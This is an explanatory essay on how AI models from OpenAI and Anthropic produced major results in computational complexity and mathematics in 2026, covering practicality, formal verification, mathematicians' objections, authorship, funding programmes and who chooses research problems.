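3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the usual method takes about *n*² steps. The usual method for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of *n* points takes about *n*³. Theorists had long assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and on that basis argued that many other problems are hard. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

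The new 3SUM method matters to theorists because it shows that the exponent in the running time can fall at all, but the saving is far too small to matter in practice. Ignoring constant factors, the method is faster by a factor of *n*^0.0008, which is less than 2% for a billion numbers. Halving the work would take a list of about 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers.

A day later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, highlighted a method for multiplying matrices in about *n*^2.25 steps, compared with *n*³ for the schoolbook method, and a proof of the unique games conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many problems, no efficient algorithm can improve on the best approximations already known. OpenAI wrote both proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Fortnow thought that, if the whole collection held up, theory had advanced more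 in a day than in the previous three decades.

Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, which asks whether some setting of *n* yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI's algorithm, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, explain, brings the exponent down to roughly

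*n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*)

which eventually falls below *cn* for any *c*. It does so extremely slowly. If the constant that the formula leaves out were 1, the exponent would still be 0.97*n* for a million variables, and 0.49*n* for as many variables as there are atoms in the observable universe.

The algorithm itself is even less practical. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own settings that the better of the algorithm's two versions tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow (2026) expects that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that working 3-SAT programs use.

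Theorists had based a large body of work on the hypothesis, including arguments that certain searches through networks can't be much faster than trying every combination. Those arguments have lost their support, although that doesn't necessarily mean anyone has a faster search. The unique games proof, another AI result from the same one-month period, had the opposite effect on a large body of work, since it turned many conditional results into theorems.

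In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP differs from VNP, as the theorist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This is an algebraic relative of the question whether P equals NP, which remains open. It comes down to two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), they are

- determinant: *ad* − *bc*
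- permanent: *ad* + *bc*.

Larger tables have many more terms (*n*! for *n* rows). The determinant's minus signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find it for a large table in about *n*³ steps. Theorists had suspected since the late 1970s that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and the new proofs show that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough. Three months earlier, an OpenAI model had shown only that any formula for the permanent needs a size of order *n*⁴/log *n*. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, covers that earlier result and nine others. Fortnow called the November result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

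### What was left for theorists to do

The models did most of the proving. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the company's model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million tokens of output, perhaps ten million words. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The academics Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali later posted simpler proofs that give somewhat slower algorithms, and Fortnow and Gasarch recommend O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the result. OpenAI also arranged for Russell Impagliazzo, Mohan Paturi and Ryan Williams to study its proof. Impagliazzo and Paturi had proposed the exponential time hypothesis in 1999.

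Simplifying a proof can be valuable research. In *Reading Messy Proofs*, Fortnow (2026) recalls checking every step of a difficult manuscript as a new graduate student in 1985, then having nothing to say when his supervisor asked for the intuition. He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof. He answers complaints that OpenAI's papers are badly written by saying that early versions of human proofs often were too, and that a reader who gets stuck can now ask an AI for help.

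In 2016 Henry Yuen proved a weaker form of a theorem about repeated quantum games. The stronger form remained one of his favourite open problems, and he always meant to return to it, but an OpenAI model proved it before he did. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen was gratified that the proof started where his paper had stopped.

Departments also have to decide whom to hire when a candidate's theorems may be mostly a model's work. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, asks whether they would be rewarding good prompting and access to more expensive models. He recommends guidelines from a group of theory faculty, who would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them. The guidelines could make theory hiring fairer, but they would not add posts. Fortnow notes that a company might wait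 until AI's role in research was clearer, but departments tend to fill a post because they may not have it next year.

### Proofs about software

Formal verification means proving that a program has some property for every possible input, instead of testing a sample. Researchers in programming languages and logic developed the methods, but few organisations could afford to use them. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, the standard example, took 20 person-years.

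In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. One set of proofs, described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size.

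Multiplying the 123 libraries by seL4's 20 person-years would overstate the labor saved, because the seL4 proof establishes that the kernel's code does what its specification requires, a much stronger claim than freedom from one kind of error. A library could pass Anthropic's check and still return wrong answers, or fail on a longer input. Even so, checking over a hundred libraries would have been impractical with the labor that verification used to require, and the people who use that software benefit.

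AI tools that help with proofs let verification researchers spend more time on what a program ought to guarantee, which is hard to state precisely. The effect on their job prospects is less clear, because easier proofs could lead many more companies to want specialists or let each company manage with fewer.

Some of what AI has returned to theory relies on earlier spending outside AI. Lean began at Microsoft Research as a project in logic and programming languages, and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and science, helped pay for its development, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). AI companies now depend on Lean to show that their models' proofs are right.

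### The objections from mathematics

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. The problem was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI said it had started work on the problem only a week earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

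Three days later 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because mathematicians want understanding and a solution is only a proxy for it. Many of the signatories made their names on famous problems, so they are hardly neutral, but they also have less to fear for their careers than almost anyone else in mathematics.

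Problems with OpenAI's October manuscripts lend them some support. In one paper the model used +1 where its own conventions required −1, and a quantity that should have been zero was not. OpenAI withdrew that paper the next day, and two others that relied on the same construction. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean material, which leaves people to check the rest. It also quotes Justin Solomon, a computer scientist at MIT, who gave up on the Navier–Stokes proof within the first few pages. Solomon can use Lean to confirm that a proof is correct, but not to learn why the result is true.

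The Navier–Stokes announcement also started a dispute over credit. Outside mathematicians had unpublished research on related questions, and rumours spread about where OpenAI's proof had come from. OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Axios raises the wider question of whether researchers can trust AI companies' tools with unpublished discoveries. Mathematicians who decide they can't will lose much of the benefit of those tools, even if the suspicion is unfounded.

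There is no agreement on who should be listed as the author of a proof that a model wrote. OpenAI lists itself as a company. Anthropic did the same for its 3-SAT paper but has listed Claude as the author of other work. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI. Authorship matters partly because universities and funders use it to decide who gets posts and grants.

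### Money for mathematicians and theorists

The largest new fund came after the protests, in October 2026, when the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians adapt to AI. OpenAI pledged $5 million, and 凤凰网 gives the same figure for Anthropic, whose share includes computing and access to Claude. That would leave $5 million for the foundation. Researchers will apply for support for workshops, conferences and similar activities. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) quotes an objection from the Association for Human Mathematics: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

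An older programme, the AI for Math Fund, started with $9.2 million from the trading firm XTX Markets. It offers grants of up to $1 million over 24 months, according to Georgia Tech, and its first round supported 29 projects, MIT News reports. Computing theorists Raghu Meka of UCLA and Pravesh Kothari of Princeton won a grant for methods that search for proofs automatically, to be tested partly on the family of problems that includes 3-SAT, according to UCLA Computer Science.

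| Programme | Size | What researchers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic | $15 million | Money, computing and AI access |
| AI for Math Fund | $9.2 million at launch | Grants for AI tools and research |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Up to 200,000 people | Free subscriptions |
| Anthropic's AI for Science | 20 partners highlighted | Free Claude credits |

The first two come to $24.2 million. If it were all cash, it would pay for about 220 years of doctoral study at Michigan's cost of $110,000 a year, or 44 five-year doctorates. NSF's core computing call offers more than ten times as much. The US military also funds AI in mathematics through DARPA's Exponentiating Mathematics programme. If DARPA reports the programme as AI, it is probably a small part of a budget line that came to $242 million in the 2026 request.

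Free access reaches far more people. OpenAI received over 13,000 applications for the first wave of its scheme and chose the first 10,000 users by lottery, according to its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). It has since raised the limit to 200,000, according to its *Broadening access to AI for scientists*. At the original price of $20 a month, 200,000 subscriptions would be worth $48 million a year, about twice the two funds together, but a theorist can't use a subscription to pay a student. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) likewise describes credits, and it lists mathematics but not computing among the fields of the projects supported so far.

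Nearly all of this support is for work that uses AI, builds it or checks what it produces. The Simons Foundation's next call for institutes, for example, is titled *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026). A theorist studying algorithms without AI gains very little, apart from the older company award schemes that include algorithms or cryptography. These programmes also pay mainly for projects, meetings and software, so they do little to replace the professorships that departments have stopped advertising.

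### Who chooses the problems

Companies now decide which problems their strongest models work on. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems for the October release and solved 372, counting each group of related manuscripts as one problem. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, an independent group of mathematicians guides how the company's results are reviewed and communicated. That work comes after the problems have been chosen.

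So far the companies have mostly adopted academics' priorities. Theorists made the Exponential Time Hypothesis and VP versus VNP famous decades before any company took an interest. But few problems are famous, so choosing by fame leads competitors to the same ones. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis independently in the same month and released their VP and VNP proofs on the same day. This looks like the crowding that Hopenhayn and Squintani predict when researchers race for the most valuable problems. Once a computer has checked the first proof, a second adds little certainty, though it may contain a new idea. The computing time spent on it might have settled an obscure question that only twenty people care about, and a small field may need the most help with questions like that.

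A company can also influence what academics work on after it publishes its results. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls its manuscripts "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to understand them. The experts are free to decline, and many would want to study these proofs anyway. But explaining a model's answers leaves them less time for their own questions, and the Simons money will encourage more of them to do this work.

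Academics can put their own questions to the models that companies have released, but those models may not be enough. About a month before Yuen learned of OpenAI's proof, he tried the same problem on GPT-5.5 and made little progress. If companies let outside researchers propose problems for their unreleased models, as astronomers apply for telescope time, theorists could direct some of that work themselves.
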